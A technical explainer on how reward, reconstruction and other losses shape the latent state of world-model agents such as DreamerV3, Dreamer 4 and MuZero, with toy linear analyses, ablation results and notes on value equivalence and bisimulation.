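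The predictor can also produce a latent state that the encoder wouldn't, because it draws each variable in $z_t$ independently, given $h_t$. If two variables both record the landing, 42% of imagined samples will have one variable coding for a landed craft and the other for a wreck. The reward head hasn't been trained on that combination. The representation loss discourages such duplication, since every extra copy adds to the KL, and Hafner and colleagues give this kind of predictor as a reason for including that loss.

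DreamerV2 used one KL loss and weighted its gradient 0.8 for the predictor and 0.2 for the encoder. This avoids pulling the encoder hard towards a predictor that has barely trained. DreamerV2 also needed a different overall KL weight for each domain, 0.1 on Atari and 1 for continuous control, whereas DreamerV3 uses the same weights across domains. DreamerV3 also mixes 1% of a uniform distribution into both $q$ and $p$. With 64 codes per variable, this limits each variable's contribution to about 8.8 nats, which prevents spikes in the loss.

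In all of this training, the model predicts only one step ahead, from an $h_t$ computed from the encoder's earlier samples and the recorded actions. No term in the loss compares later imagined latent states, such as the tenth in a rollout, with anything from the recorded data. Since the reward head is trained only on latent states the encoder computes from observations, its accuracy in imagination depends on how closely the predictor's samples resemble the encoder's.

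### Unrolling the model in MuZero

MuZero trains on a stretch of replayed experience by running its model forward. Schrittwieser and colleagues give the loss as

$$l_t=\sum_{k=0}^{K}\Big[l^r(u_{t+k},r^k)+l^v(z_{t+k},v^k)+l^p(\pi_{t+k},\mathbf p^k)\Big]+c\lVert\theta\rVert^2,$$

with $K=5$. The targets are the true reward $u$, the value target $z$ (a number, unrelated to Dreamer's $z_t$) and the search's policy $\pi$. The last term keeps the weights $\theta$ small. The dynamics function hasn't run yet at $k=0$, so the reward head has something to learn only from $k=1$.

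In MuZero, the gradient from an error in the third predicted reward passes back through all three applications of the dynamics function $g$ and into the encoder. MuZero draws no random codes on the way, so it needs no straight-through estimator. Its encoder receives only frames up to time $t$, so it has to record whatever in those frames makes a later touchdown predictable. DreamerV3's encoder also receives the frame that shows the touchdown, so it can record the touchdown directly.

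To keep the gradients from growing with the number of steps, Schrittwieser and colleagues multiply the loss of each head by $1/K$ and halve the gradient at the start of each application of $g$. Without the halving, the first application would receive the full error signal from its own step and all four later ones. If every step has an error signal of size 1, halving keeps the total at any application below $1+\tfrac12+\tfrac14+\dots=2$.

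The halving also reduces how much distant rewards train the encoder. If we ignore how the network's weights change the signal, an error in the first reward prediction reaches the encoder multiplied by $\tfrac15\times\tfrac12=0.1$. For the fifth reward, the factor is $\tfrac15\times\tfrac1{32}$, or about 0.006. The observed latent state therefore gets most of its direct reward training from the next reward or two.

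On each five-step stretch, the reward head makes its first prediction from an observed latent state and the other four from imagined ones, all along the actions that the agent took. If the lander can choose among three actions, there are $3^5=243$ possible five-action sequences from any point, and a replayed stretch supplies true rewards for only one of them. The search can also go deeper than the five steps used in training.

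Training on imagined latent states lets the head adapt to the model's weaknesses. If the state the model predicts three steps ahead doesn't determine whether the lander will hit the pad, MuZero's head learns to predict the average reward, as it does when the outcome is random. DreamerV3's head can't adapt this way because it trains with the touchdown frame available.

MuZero's loss has no counterpart to Dreamer's KL terms, so it doesn't require the third imagined state, for example, to match the encoding of the third real frame. The two can differ as long as the heads make the right predictions from both. MuZero does rescale every latent state so that its entries lie between 0 and 1, which gives observed and imagined states the same range.

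### Which errors reach the encoder

The agents also differ in which heads help to shape the latent state.

| Agent | Reconstruction | Reward | Value | Policy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First Dreamer, DreamerV2 | yes | yes | no | no |
| DreamerV3 | yes | yes | yes, on replayed data | no |
| MuZero on Atari | no decoder | yes | yes | yes |
| MuZero on board games | no decoder | no reward loss | yes | yes |

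DreamerV2 holds its model fixed while the actor and critic learn, so their errors don't train the latent state. Its code also has a setting that lists which heads can train the latent state. Removing reward from the list puts a stop-gradient in front of the reward head, so the head still learns from its errors but those errors no longer train the latent state.

In the first Dreamer, and in DreamerV2 on continuous control, the actor learns by differentiating the predicted return through the reward head and the dynamics model back to its own actions. This update changes only the actor's weights. It depends on the slope of the head's output across imagined latent states, as well as on the output itself. DreamerV3 instead uses the Reinforce method, which makes an action more likely if it led to a better return than the critic predicted. Reinforce uses the predicted reward but not its slope, so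 an error in the slope has no direct effect on the actor's update.

DreamerV3 also trains its latent state with a value gradient, which is easy to overlook. Hafner and colleagues mention it when they describe an experiment that blocked the reward and value gradients, in which reconstruction mattered more. *DreamerV3 in a nutshell*, the documentation of a PyTorch reimplementation, explains that the critic's loss on replayed data backpropagates through the input latent states and so trains the networks that produced them. The targets for this loss combine real rewards with returns from imagined rollouts, so a wrong reward prediction in imagination can distort the value target and, through it, the encoder's training.

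To keep task rewards out of DreamerV3's latent state, a designer has to block gradients from both the reward head and the critic's replay loss. *Building World Models from Intrinsic Motivation* (2026) does this during a pretraining phase by placing a stop-gradient before the reward head and removing the critic's replay loss.

The pseudocode below marks every stop-gradient with `sg`. The slow critic is a running average of the critic's weights, which steadies the critic's training.

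```
# critic_loss(s, R): error against R, plus a pull towards sg(slow_critic(s))

# DreamerV3: replayed data
h, z = sg(latent state stored in the buffer)
for t = 1 ... 64:
    h = recurrent_update(h, z, a[t-1])
    p = dynamics_predictor(h)
    q = encoder(h, x[t])
    z = one_hot(draw(q)) + q - sg(q)                  # straight-through
    loss += reconstruction_loss(h, z, x[t])
    loss += reward_loss(h, z, r[t])                   # no sg: trains h and z
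    loss += continuation_loss(h, z, c[t])
    loss += 1.0 * max(1, KL(sg(q), p))
    loss += 0.1 * max(1, KL(q, sg(p)))
    loss += 0.3 * critic_loss((h, z), sg(R_replay[t]))  # no sg on h and z

# DreamerV3: imagined rollouts
s = sg(starting and imagined latent states)
R = sg(returns from predicted rewards and values)
loss += critic_loss(s, R)
loss += -sg((R - critic(s)) / scale) * log actor(a | s) - entropy_bonus

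# MuZero: replayed data
s = encoder(frames up to t)
loss += (value_loss(s) + policy_loss(s)) / 5
for k = 1 ... 5:
    s = 0.5 * s + 0.5 * sg(s)                         # same value, half the gradient
    r, s = dynamics(s, a[t+k])                        # recorded action
    loss += (reward_loss(r, u[t+k]) + value_loss(s) + policy_loss(s)) / 5
```

Terms with equal weights in these sums can still differ in influence. DreamerV3 gives reconstruction and reward a weight of 1 each, but a colour image of 64 by 64 pixels contains 12,288 numbers, and the PyTorch version sums the errors over all of them. An average error of 0.001 per number contributes about 12 to the loss. A reward head that spreads its probability evenly over 255 bins contributes $\ln 255$, or about 5.5, and a trained head on a task with rare rewards contributes far less. These figures are only a rough guide to influence, because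 a large loss can have a small gradient. MuZero has no image term. Its more data-efficient variant, MuZero Reanalyze, also cuts the weight of the value loss to 0.25 and leaves reward and policy at 1, which further raises reward's share of the training signal.

### Dreamer 4 trains in stages

In the first of Dreamer 4's three training stages, Hafner and colleagues train a tokenizer, which serves as the encoder, to compress and reconstruct video frames. They hide up to 90% of the patches in an image, so the tokenizer has to fill in what is missing. They then freeze the tokenizer and train a transformer as the dynamics model. The transformer receives noisy versions of the tokenizer's outputs and any recorded actions, and learns to restore the clean outputs.

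In the second stage, Hafner and colleagues add the heads. They insert extra inputs called agent tokens that specify which of 20 Minecraft tasks to pursue. Small policy and reward heads read the transformer's output at these tokens and learn to predict the recorded actions and rewards. Each head predicts the present step and up to eight steps ahead, with a separate output layer for each distance, so learning to predict later rewards need not make the prediction for the present step less accurate.

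Agent tokens can attend to the image and action tokens, but not the reverse. Otherwise the model could predict a diamond because the task is to find one, whatever the agent does. This rule restricts the forward pass but doesn't stop gradients, so reward and policy errors still flow back into the transformer's weights and can alter the internal state from which the heads predict. They can't alter the tokenizer's compressed frames, so any detail the tokenizer discarded in the first stage can't be recovered, even if a reward depends on it.

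Hafner and colleagues keep the video-prediction loss running in the second stage to preserve what the transformer has learned. Half the sequences are a uniform sample of the recordings, and the other half show somebody completing a task. The policy head learns only from the successful half, while the dynamics loss uses only the uniform half, because training on successes would make the model's predictions too optimistic. Oversampling rare rewards, which helped DreamerV3's head in the experiments by Lee and colleagues, could have the same effect in an agent that applies all its losses to the same data.

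Dreamer 4 balances its losses by dividing each one by a running estimate of its root mean square. If the reward loss is typically 0.05 and the dynamics loss 2, both come out near 1. If the head then misses a rare reward and has a loss of 4, that loss would count as 80. This should preserve the reward loss's influence on the transformer as most predictions become easy, but it also makes that influence depend on how predictable rewards have recently been.

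The reward head trains on noisy inputs in this stage because Hafner and colleagues reuse the pretraining setup. This probably helps later, when its inputs are generated frames with small flaws. But like DreamerV3's head, it learns from recorded frames and actions, with no true rewards for the model's own rollouts.

In the third stage, the transformer generates rollouts from recorded starting points, the reward head labels them, and training updates only the policy and value heads. Because the transformer is frozen, errors in imagined returns can't reach the latent state through the critic, as they can in DreamerV3. Hafner and colleagues found that updating the whole transformer in this stage brought a small further gain but took more compute. They also had to keep applying the dynamics and reward losses so that the model and the reward head kept working while the policy trained on them.

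## Deciding how strongly reward should shape the latent state

A designer can leave the reward gradient at its ordinary weight, multiply it by 10 or 100, or keep it out of the latent state with a stop-gradient. The choice matters most when the latent state is too small to hold both the details of the image and the facts that determine reward. A small linear model shows how the two compete for capacity.

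### A latent state with room for one number

Suppose an observation has two independent features with mean zero: $x_1$, with variance 100, and $x_2$, with variance 1. For the lander, $x_1$ might be the brightness of the ground and $x_2$ the craft's sideways drift. The reward equals $x_2$. The latent state is a single number $z$, and the encoder, decoder and reward head are all linear. With a reconstruction weight of 1 and a reward weight of $w$, training minimises

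$$L=\mathbb E(x_1-\hat x_1)^2+\mathbb E(x_2-\hat x_2)^2+w\,\mathbb E(r-\hat r)^2.$$

The scale of $z$ doesn't matter, because the decoder and the head can undo it. We can therefore give $z$ a variance of 1 and write it as

$$z=\cos\theta\,\frac{x_1}{10}+\sin\theta\,x_2.$$

At $\theta=0$ the latent state encodes only the brightness, and at 90 degrees only the drift. The best linear prediction of a feature from $z$ reduces its error from the full variance by the square of its covariance with $z$. These covariances are $10\cos\theta$ for $x_1$ and $\sin\theta$ for $x_2$, which leaves errors of $100\sin^2\theta$ and $\cos^2\theta$. The reward is $x_2$, so its error is also $\cos^2\theta$, and the total is

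$$L=100\sin^2\theta+(1+w)\cos^2\theta.$$

Since $\sin^2\theta$ and $\cos^2\theta$ add up to 1, this is a weighted average of 100 and $1+w$, so its minimum is the smaller of the two. The best latent state therefore encodes only the brightness when $w$ is below 99 and only the drift when $w$ is above 99. At exactly 99, every mixture is equally good.

Raising the reward weight from 0 to 98 therefore changes nothing. The latent state contains no information about the reward, and the head can do no better than always predict zero.

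With two numbers, the latent state holds both features and the conflict disappears. In general, a linear latent state with $d$ numbers keeps the $d$ features with the largest variance, after multiplying the variance of the reward feature by $1+w$. Suppose there are five irrelevant features, with variances of 100, 50, 20, 5 and 2, and the reward feature still has a variance of 1. The reward weight then has to exceed these thresholds:

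| Numbers in the latent state | Reward weight needed to keep the reward feature |
|---|---|
| 1 | above 99 |
| 2 | above 49 |
| 3 | above 19 |
| 4 | above 4 |
| 5 | above 1 |
| 6 | any, even 0 |

Dreamer makes the switch more gradual still, because its representation loss penalises information instead of fixing how many features fit. Suppose the features are Gaussian and the penalty is $\beta$ per nat stored. Reducing a feature's weighted error from its weighted variance $s$ to $e$ takes $\tfrac12\ln(s/e)$ nats, so the agent minimises $e+\tfrac{\beta}{2}\ln(s/e)$. This gives $e=\beta/2$ when $s>\beta/2$. If $s$ is below $\beta/2$, the agent stores nothing about the feature.

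With $\beta=10$, the latent state ignores the drift until $w$ exceeds 4. At $w=9$ it captures half of the drift's variance, and at $w=99$ it captures 95%. It also captures 95% of the variance in brightness at any $w$, so the two features no longer crowd each other out. (Dreamer charges only for what the dynamics predictor couldn't foresee, so a predictable feature costs less than this.)

Real encoders are nonlinear and have limited training time, so these thresholds don't carry over to an actual agent. They do show that the effect of reward can barely change over a wide range of loss weights and then change sharply.

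### Blocking the reward gradient

*Mastering Atari with Discrete World Models* reports the broadest test of blocking gradients into the latent state. It trained DreamerV2 on 55 Atari games for 200 million frames each. One variant had a stop-gradient in front of the reward head, and another kept the image gradients out of the latent state. A result within 5% of the full agent's score counted as a tie.

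| Gradient blocked | Games with a higher score | Games with a lower score | Ties | Average score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | – | – | 0.25 |
| Reward | 15 | 22 | 18 | 0.24 |
| Image | 3 | 51 | 1 | 0.01 |

The average score is relative to the human world record on each game, and anything above the record counts as 1. The agent hardly learned to play without image gradients, but it did about as well without reward gradients as with them. If blocking reward gradients made no difference, a split at least as uneven as 15 to 22 would occur by chance about a third of the time.

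Another average, the mean score relative to a professional gamer, seems to conflict with this result. It fell from 11.33 to 6.18 when the researchers blocked the reward gradient. But it also fell to 5.95 when they removed layer normalisation, which left the capped average at 0.25. The mean depends heavily on a few games that the gamer played badly, so one or two of them probably explain both drops.

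"Mastering Atari with Discrete World Models", the DreamerV2 paper, suggests that blocking reward gradients helped on some games because a latent state that isn't specialised for past rewards may generalise better to new situations. The paper doesn't test this explanation, and some of the 15 improvements are probably noise.

Hafner and colleagues blocked gradients in DreamerV3 on 14 more varied tasks and found that it also depended mainly on reconstruction. Because they removed the reward and value gradients together, the result doesn't isolate the reward gradient's effect. But the finding makes it plausible to train most of a world model on video without rewards, as Dreamer 4 later did.

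In both experiments, reconstruction usually preserved enough information for the head to predict reward. Reconstruction is least reliable when the reward depends on something small. On Video Pinball, where the ball occupies one of the 4,096 input pixels, DreamerV2 did worse than the model-free agents it was compared with. The researchers suspect that the reconstruction loss did too little to make the model encode the ball. A decoder that leaves out the ball can still have a very low loss.

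Robot tasks have the same problem. In *FOCUS*, a paper on world models that represent objects separately, Dreamer's decoder often rendered small, low-contrast objects, such as a banana, as cloudy patches. A reward for grasping the banana would depend on the detail missing from the patch.

### Raising the reward weight

Ma, Wu and colleagues (2024), in *HarmonyDream*, instead increased the influence of reward. They worked mainly with DreamerV2 on simulated robot-arm tasks from the Meta-world benchmark, where the reward loss was about a hundred times smaller than the observation loss, mostly because the observation loss sums errors over the whole image. DreamerV3's two-hot loss raises the reward loss, but on RLBench, a second robot benchmark, the reward loss was still about a hundred times smaller.

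Ma and colleagues tried reward weights of 1, 10 and 100 on three tasks: pulling up a lever, pulling a handle and hammering. Higher weights let the agent learn from much less experience. The best weight varied by task, with 100 working better for the lever and 10 for the handle.

Another experiment tested how the reward weight changes the model when exploration is held fixed. Two agents trained on the same recording of 250,000 steps of the lever task, one with a reward weight of 1 and the other with a weight of 100. Each model then received 15 frames of an episode in which an agent with the default weight had failed to lift the lever, and predicted the next 35 frames from the actions alone. The model with a weight of 1 had learned a false link between the movements of the arm and the lever, and it predicted wrong transitions and rewards. The model with a weight of 100 did not make these errors.

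That is a single episode, which Ma and colleagues chose because the default agent failed in it. As a broader check, they trained a separate network to predict the true positions of the relevant objects from the latent state. Its errors on held-out data were lower for agents with higher reward weights, so the latent state itself had improved.

A higher weight also multiplies the gradients inside the reward head, but this probably has little effect on how fast the head learns. DreamerV2 uses the Adam optimiser, which divides each gradient by a running estimate of its size and so largely cancels a constant factor. The extra weight mainly affects the encoder and the dynamics model, where reward gradients mix with gradients from the other losses.

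When Ma and colleagues removed the observation loss and relied on reward alone, the agent learned less efficiently and its results varied widely between runs. Reward prediction also got worse. After 35 frames of an unseen sequence, a model trained with a reward weight of 100 and no observation loss predicted the next 15 rewards with a mean squared error of 0.416. Adding the observation loss at a weight of 1 reduced the error to 0.379.

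In the linear example, reconstruction could only leave less of the latent state for predicting reward, but in a real agent it also helps the encoder learn to detect objects. That is hard to learn from reward alone, which is a single number per step.

### Learning the weight

Testing several weights on every task is expensive, so Ma and colleagues let the agent adjust them during training. Their loss is

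$$\mathcal L=\sum_{i\in\{o,r,d\}}\left[\frac{\mathcal L_i}{\sigma_i}+\ln(1+\sigma_i)\right],$$

where $o$, $r$ and $d$ stand for the observation loss, the reward loss and the KL loss that trains the dynamics. Each $\sigma_i$ is a positive number that the agent learns along with its other parameters, and $1/\sigma_i$ is the weight on that loss. The logarithm keeps $\sigma_i$ from growing without limit, which would shrink all the weights to zero. For a loss with average $\bar{\mathcal L}$, setting the derivative with respect to $\sigma$ to zero gives

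$$-\frac{\bar{\mathcal L}}{\sigma^2}+\frac{1}{1+\sigma}=0,\qquad \sigma=\frac{\bar{\mathcal L}+\sqrt{\bar{\mathcal L}^2+4\bar{\mathcal L}}}{2}.$$

A simpler version with $\ln\sigma$ in place of $\ln(1+\sigma)$ has its minimum at $\sigma=\bar{\mathcal L}$, so every weighted loss averages 1. The two versions differ most for small losses:

| Average loss | Weight with $\ln(1+\sigma)$ | Weight with $\ln\sigma$ |
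|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.0099 | 0.01 |
| 1 | 0.62 | 1 |
| 0.01 | 9.5 | 100 |

If the observation loss averages 100 and the reward loss 1, the agent weights reward about 62 times as heavily as observation. The added 1 limits the reward weight when the reward loss is very small. In a test on a four-legged robot, the version without it weighted reward so heavily that the dynamics loss diverged and performance suffered.

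The formula also amplifies rare surprises less than Dreamer 4's method of dividing each loss by its typical size. In the earlier example of a missed reward, Dreamer 4's method turned a loss of 4 into 80. This formula multiplies the same loss by a weight of 4, giving 16.

Within a million steps, DreamerV2 with learned weights reached success rates above 75% on Meta-world's Push task and above 90% on Assembly, while the unmodified agent learned no useful policy for either. Learned weights also raised the success rate on two RLBench tasks by 28 and 50 percentage points. They beat hand-tuned weights on most of the tasks where Ma and colleagues compared the two.

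They then applied the method to DreamerV3 on 26 Atari games, with about two hours of play per game. The mean score rose to 136.5% of human performance, from 108% in their own runs of the unmodified agent. About half of that gain came from Gopher, where the score rose from 4,936 to 13,043. The median, which is much less sensitive to one game, rose from 42% to 67%, so other games improved too.

Raising the reward weight brought only small gains on Crafter and on most of the standard control tasks that Ma and colleagues tried, where the objects that matter are easy to see. They found no evidence that it hurt performance on these visually clean benchmarks. This supports their explanation that a higher reward weight helps when relevant details are small or when irrelevant ones fill the image.

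### Encoders that the task never trains

Freezing a pretrained encoder prevents the reward, reconstruction and dynamics losses from changing what it extracts from an image, whereas a stop-gradient at the reward head blocks only the reward loss's gradient.

In *The Surprising Ineffectiveness of Pre-Trained Visual Representations for Model-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2024), Schneider, Krug and colleagues replaced most of the encoder in DreamerV3 and TD-MPC2 with a frozen, pre-trained vision network followed by one trainable linear layer. TD-MPC2 has no decoder and plans in its latent state. The vision networks included CLIP, trained on images with captions, and VC-1, built for robotics. Across ten control tasks, agents that learned their encoder from scratch mostly needed no more data than those with frozen networks, and often needed less. They also generally coped better with colours and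 shapes they hadn't seen in training.

Schneider and colleagues also pretrained autoencoders on images from the tasks themselves and froze them. These autoencoders did no better than an encoder trained from scratch, so unfamiliar images weren't the whole problem.

To look for the cause, they trained agents on a pendulum task and measured prediction errors on 200 recorded trajectories. Agents with frozen encoders predicted the next latent state about as well as the others but were generally worse at predicting reward. Across agents, reward error correlated with performance at −0.66 ($p=0.004$), compared with −0.22 for dynamics error ($p=0.4$).

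The comparison between these correlations is weaker than it looks. The performance scores come from other tasks in the same suite, not from the pendulum. The p-values are also consistent with pooling all 17 agents, 13 based on DreamerV3 and four on TD-MPC2. The dynamics error is a KL divergence for the first group and a squared error for the second, so pooling them would mix numbers in the thousands with numbers below 1, which could hide a real relationship. The reward errors share a unit, which makes the −0.66 correlation more credible, though one of the frozen networks had low reward error and performed poorly.

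Schneider and colleagues conclude that pretrained networks may lack information that the reward head needs. Their plots of the latent states fit this idea, since states with similar rewards lay close together when the encoder was trained from scratch but were more mixed when it was frozen. But freezing an encoder removes every training signal from the task, so the experiment can't show how much of the damage comes from the missing reward gradient. In the DreamerV2 experiment that blocked the reward gradient, the encoder still learned from the game's images.

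### Decoder-free designs

A designer can also remove reconstruction rather than rebalance it against reward. MuZero does this, and its model only has to be value-equivalent, meaning that it gives correct value updates for a chosen set of policies and value functions. Ma and colleagues' results suggest that such an agent needs a signal besides reward, at least when experience is limited. Recent decoder-free agents differ mainly in which signal they add.

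*MuDreamer* (Burchi and Timofte, 2024) replaces DreamerV3's reconstruction signal with two prediction tasks. A value head predicts the return, which trains the latent state even on steps without reward. An action head predicts the action the agent just took from the previous latent state and the features of the new image, so the encoder has to capture what the agent's actions change in the image.

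On 20 standard control tasks with plain backgrounds, MuDreamer averaged 785 points out of a possible 1,000, against 740 for DreamerV3. Burchi and Timofte then replaced the backgrounds with videos filmed from moving cars. DreamerV3's average fell to 84 and MuDreamer's to 517. DreamerV3's decoded images showed the road scenes in detail but often left out the robot. In a task where the agent must catch a ball in a cup, DreamerV3 scored 28 and MuDreamer scored 905.

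This closely resembles the linear example, with the moving background as the high-variance feature. But the results also show how much the agent relies on the additional heads:

| Version of MuDreamer, plain backgrounds | Mean score |
|---|---|
| Full agent | 785 |
| Without the action head | 648 |
| Without the value head | 629 |
| Without either | 505 |

The last version still learns from reward, the continuation flag and the KL terms, and its score of 505 is well above zero. But most of these tasks give frequent rewards. On a task where the agent gets no reward until it has swung a pole upright, the full MuDreamer scored 582 with plain backgrounds, below DreamerV3's 793, and zero with video backgrounds.

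Without reconstruction, training can also collapse, with the encoder giving nearly the same output for every image because such an output is very easy to predict. Burchi and Timofte found that on some tasks the variation in the encoder's features shrank to zero unless they added batch normalisation, which rescales features using their spread across a batch.

EfficientZero adds an extra training signal to MuZero, a consistency loss that links imagined and observed latent states. The dynamics function predicts the imagined state, the encoder computes the observed state from the real next frame, and the loss trains the imagined state to match the observed one. A stop-gradient on the observed state keeps the loss from pulling the target towards the prediction, which helps prevent collapse. Burchi and Timofte credit this loss with EfficientZero's better performance on limited data. TD-MPC2 uses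 the same general approach for continuous actions.

*Dreamer-CDP* (2026) brings this idea to DreamerV3. The encoder first turns each frame into a vector of features $u_t$ that depends on that frame alone. A predictor then estimates these features from the recurrent state $h_t$, which the agent computes before it receives the frame. The loss is

$$\mathcal L_{\text{CDP}}=-\cos\big(\operatorname{sg}(u_t),\hat u_t\big),$$

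which is lowest when the two vectors point in the same direction. Its gradient runs through $h_t$ into the encoding of earlier frames, and so rewards the model for storing whatever helps to predict later features.

The tests used Crafter, whose score gives extra credit for unlocking rare achievements:

| Agent | Crafter score (%) |
|---|---|
| *Dreamer-CDP* | 16.2 ± 2.1 |
| DreamerV3 | 14.5 ± 1.6 |
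| *Dreamer-CDP*, reward gradient blocked | 12.7 ± 1.6 |
| MuDreamer | 7.3 ± 2.6 |
| *Dreamer-CDP*, KL terms removed | 6.3 ± 1.9 |
| *Dreamer-CDP*, feature prediction removed | 3.2 ± 1.2 |

Feature prediction clearly matters most here. Without it, the agent is DreamerV3 without reconstruction, and it hardly learns. Blocking the reward gradient lowers the score by 3.5 points, about a fifth, which is more than the spread between runs. Reward may shape the latent state more usefully when no decoder supplies detail, but a single game is weak evidence for that. The new agent has a higher Crafter score than DreamerV3 but collected less total reward (9.8 against 11.7), which is what it was trained to maximise.

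MuDreamer's low score in the same table shows that the best extra signal depends on the task. In the control suite, almost every action visibly moves the robot. *Dreamer-CDP* suggests that Crafter's actions give an action head a much weaker signal to learn from.

### Why blocking can cost nothing while raising helps

DreamerV2 did about equally well with and without the reward gradient, yet Ma and colleagues greatly improved the same agent by strengthening that gradient. These results are compatible because the experiments tested different ranges of reward-loss weights. The DreamerV2 experiment in effect compared weights of 0 and 1 for the encoder, while Ma and colleagues compared 1 with 10 and 100. In the linear example, the latent state is the same at weights of 0 and 1 but completely different at 100. If the reward loss is a hundredth of the observation loss, blocking its gradient may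 remove a signal that was already too weak to matter.

In many Atari games, the objects that determine reward are large enough for reconstruction to preserve them, so the reward gradient adds little at any weight. But Ma and colleagues saw large gains in games such as Breakout and Gopher, which depend on small objects.

The DreamerV2 agents also trained for longer, receiving 50 million images per game, at least 50 times as many as the Meta-world agents. An encoder with that much training may capture small details that a briefly trained one misses. Ma and colleagues mainly measured how quickly agents learned, so the gains they reported might shrink with longer training.

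A direct test would compare blocked gradients with weights of 1, 10 and 100 on the same tasks, for both short and long training. Neither group did this, so the explanation from the linear example is plausible but unconfirmed.

### Choosing between the options

A designer can start by training two agents with reconstruction, one with the reward gradient blocked from the latent state and one with it at its ordinary weight, and comparing how well their reward heads predict on held-out episodes. Rewarded steps need a separate check, because a head that always predicts zero looks accurate when rewards are rare.

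If both heads predict well, reconstruction already preserves the information they need. Blocking the reward gradient is then the better choice if the latent state must later be used with other rewards, or if the recorded rewards cover only a narrow range of situations. Otherwise the designer can keep the default, since the Atari results give little reason to prefer either setting.

If both heads predict badly, both weights may lie below the threshold, as 0 and 1 do in the linear example, so the reward gradient could still be useful at a higher weight. When the observations contain the facts that determine the reward, the designer should raise the weight to 10 and then 100, or let the agent learn it, and lower it if the dynamics loss becomes unstable. The same applies if only the blocked agent predicts badly, because the reward gradient is then already helping. If the reward depends on chance,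 or the head can't predict exactly when it arrives, a higher weight won't help and the head needs a different target, such as smoothed rewards.

Removing reconstruction makes the most sense when the background is complex, constantly changing and irrelevant to the task. Even then, the agent should learn to predict something besides reward, such as its own future features, especially if it will act for a long time before receiving its first reward.

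## Checking what a reward-trained latent state keeps and drops

A latent state can support accurate reward predictions and still lack facts that a different reward would depend on. Comparing reward errors on the original task can't reveal these missing facts. A designer first has to work out which facts the reward and value losses force the latent state to hold, and then test whether the trained model's latent state also holds the others.

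### What value equivalence requires

An agent plans by using its model to compute Bellman updates. For a policy $\pi$ and any function $v$ that assigns a number to each state, the update is

$$\mathcal T_\pi v(s)=\mathbb E\big[r(s,a)+\gamma v(s')\big],$$

the expected reward plus the discounted value of the next state $s'$. A value-equivalent model gets this update right for every chosen policy and function. Grimm, Barreto and colleagues (2021), in *Proper Value Equivalence*, point out that larger sets of policies and functions rule out more models, and that with all of them only a perfect model is left.

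Proper value equivalence is a weaker condition. It requires only that each policy in the set has the same value function in the model as in the environment. Suppose the state has two parts, $x$ and $y$, and none of these value functions depends on $y$. A properly value-equivalent model can then give $y$ any dynamics. For example, if $y$ is the pattern of clouds behind the lander, the model's clouds can drift backwards or vanish.

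A model can predict the wrong rewards and still get the values right. Suppose the lander coasts for one step with a reward of 0 and then lands for +100. With $\gamma=0.997$, the values of these two states are 99.7 and 100. A model that ends the episode after the first step with a reward of 99.7 gets the first value right, and it can still get the second right too. MuZero's reward loss penalises this kind of error, but only for actions in the replay buffer.

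Grimm and colleagues prove that if a model is properly value-equivalent for all deterministic policies, any policy that is optimal in the model is also optimal in the environment. Leaving out even one policy breaks the guarantee, because that policy might be the only optimal one. They also show that a simplified version of MuZero's loss, with squared errors, bounds the model's error for just one policy, the one that collected the data, assuming that value errors are spread fairly smoothly over states. He, Moerland and colleagues (2023) found in *What model does MuZero learn?* that MuZero's model does make larger errors on policies unlike that one. When Grimm and colleagues also trained MuZero's model on the stored value functions of past policies, MuZero's median score on 57 Atari games rose slightly.

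### When two states can share a latent state

Value equivalence compares models that already share a set of states, whereas bisimulation determines which states an encoder can merge. Two states are bisimilar if every action earns the same reward in both and leads to bisimilar states with the same probabilities. *DeepMDP* (Gelada, Kumar and colleagues, 2019) gives the example of the Atari game Asteroids, where the colours of the asteroids vary at random without affecting play, so two frames that differ only in those colours are bisimilar.

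This definition treats a tiny difference in reward like a huge one, so researchers also use a graded version, the bisimulation metric:

$$d(s_1,s_2)=\max_a\Big[(1-\gamma)\,|R(s_1,a)-R(s_2,a)|+\gamma\,W_d\big(P(\cdot\mid s_1,a),P(\cdot\mid s_2,a)\big)\Big].$$

Here $R$ is the reward and $P$ the distribution over next states. The Wasserstein distance $W_d$ is the smallest average distance, measured by $d$, that probability must move to turn one distribution into the other. Since $d$ appears on both sides of the formula, one computes it by starting with all distances at zero and applying the formula repeatedly until they settle. Bisimilar states end up at distance zero, and the optimal values of any two states differ by at most $d/(1-\gamma)$.

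Gelada and colleagues connect this to training. Their DeepMDP learns an encoder $\phi$ from two errors: the reward error $L_R$, and the Wasserstein distance $L_P$ between the predicted and actual distributions of the next latent state. If these are the largest errors over all states and actions, then

$$\big|Q(s,a)-\bar Q(\phi(s),a)\big|\le\frac{L_R+\gamma K L_P}{1-\gamma}.$$

$Q$ is the true expected return after taking action $a$ in state $s$, $\bar Q$ is the model's estimate, and $K$ limits how fast that estimate can change between nearby latent states. With $\gamma=0.997$ and perfect dynamics, a reward error of 0.01 allows a value error of up to 3.3. A companion bound covers merged states:

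$$\big|Q(s_1,a)-Q(s_2,a)\big|\le K\,d_\phi(s_1,s_2)+2\,\frac{L_R+\gamma K L_P}{1-\gamma},$$

where $d_\phi$ is the distance between the two latent states. If both errors are zero, states that share a latent state must have the same value. The encoder therefore can't merge a lander above the pad with one above the gravel, but it can merge two landers that differ only in the clouds behind them.

These guarantees weaken in practice. Training reduces average errors, not the largest ones, and the averaged version of the companion bound in Gelada and colleagues' paper divides the error by how often the policy visits each state. That makes the bound almost useless for a state that makes up a millionth of the agent's experience. The companion bound also depends on the Wasserstein distance. Dreamer trains its dynamics with a KL divergence, and only the bound on value errors carries over to that case.

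Gelada and colleagues tested what such an encoder drops in DonutWorld, where an agent earns reward for running clockwise around a ring-shaped track. The encoder reduced images of 32 by 32 pixels to a two-number latent state that captured the agent's position. In a second version, the agent started on one of four identical tracks and couldn't switch. The image showed which track the agent was on, but the latent state was almost the same for all four.

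### Two lamps

A smaller example shows what information such a merger loses. A room has two lamps, A and B, and each action toggles one of them. The reward is 1 when A is on and 0 otherwise. Two latent states, "A on" and "A off", are enough to predict every reward. Toggling A switches between them, and toggling B leaves the latent state unchanged. The reward and transition errors are therefore both zero, even though the latent state doesn't record whether B is on.

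| Lamp A | Lamp B | Reward for A | Latent state | Later reward for B | Best prediction of the later reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| on | on | 1 | A on | 1 | 0.5 |
| on | off | 1 | A on | 0 | 0.5 |
| off | on | 0 | A off | 1 | 0.5 |
| off | off | 0 | A off | 0 | 0.5 |

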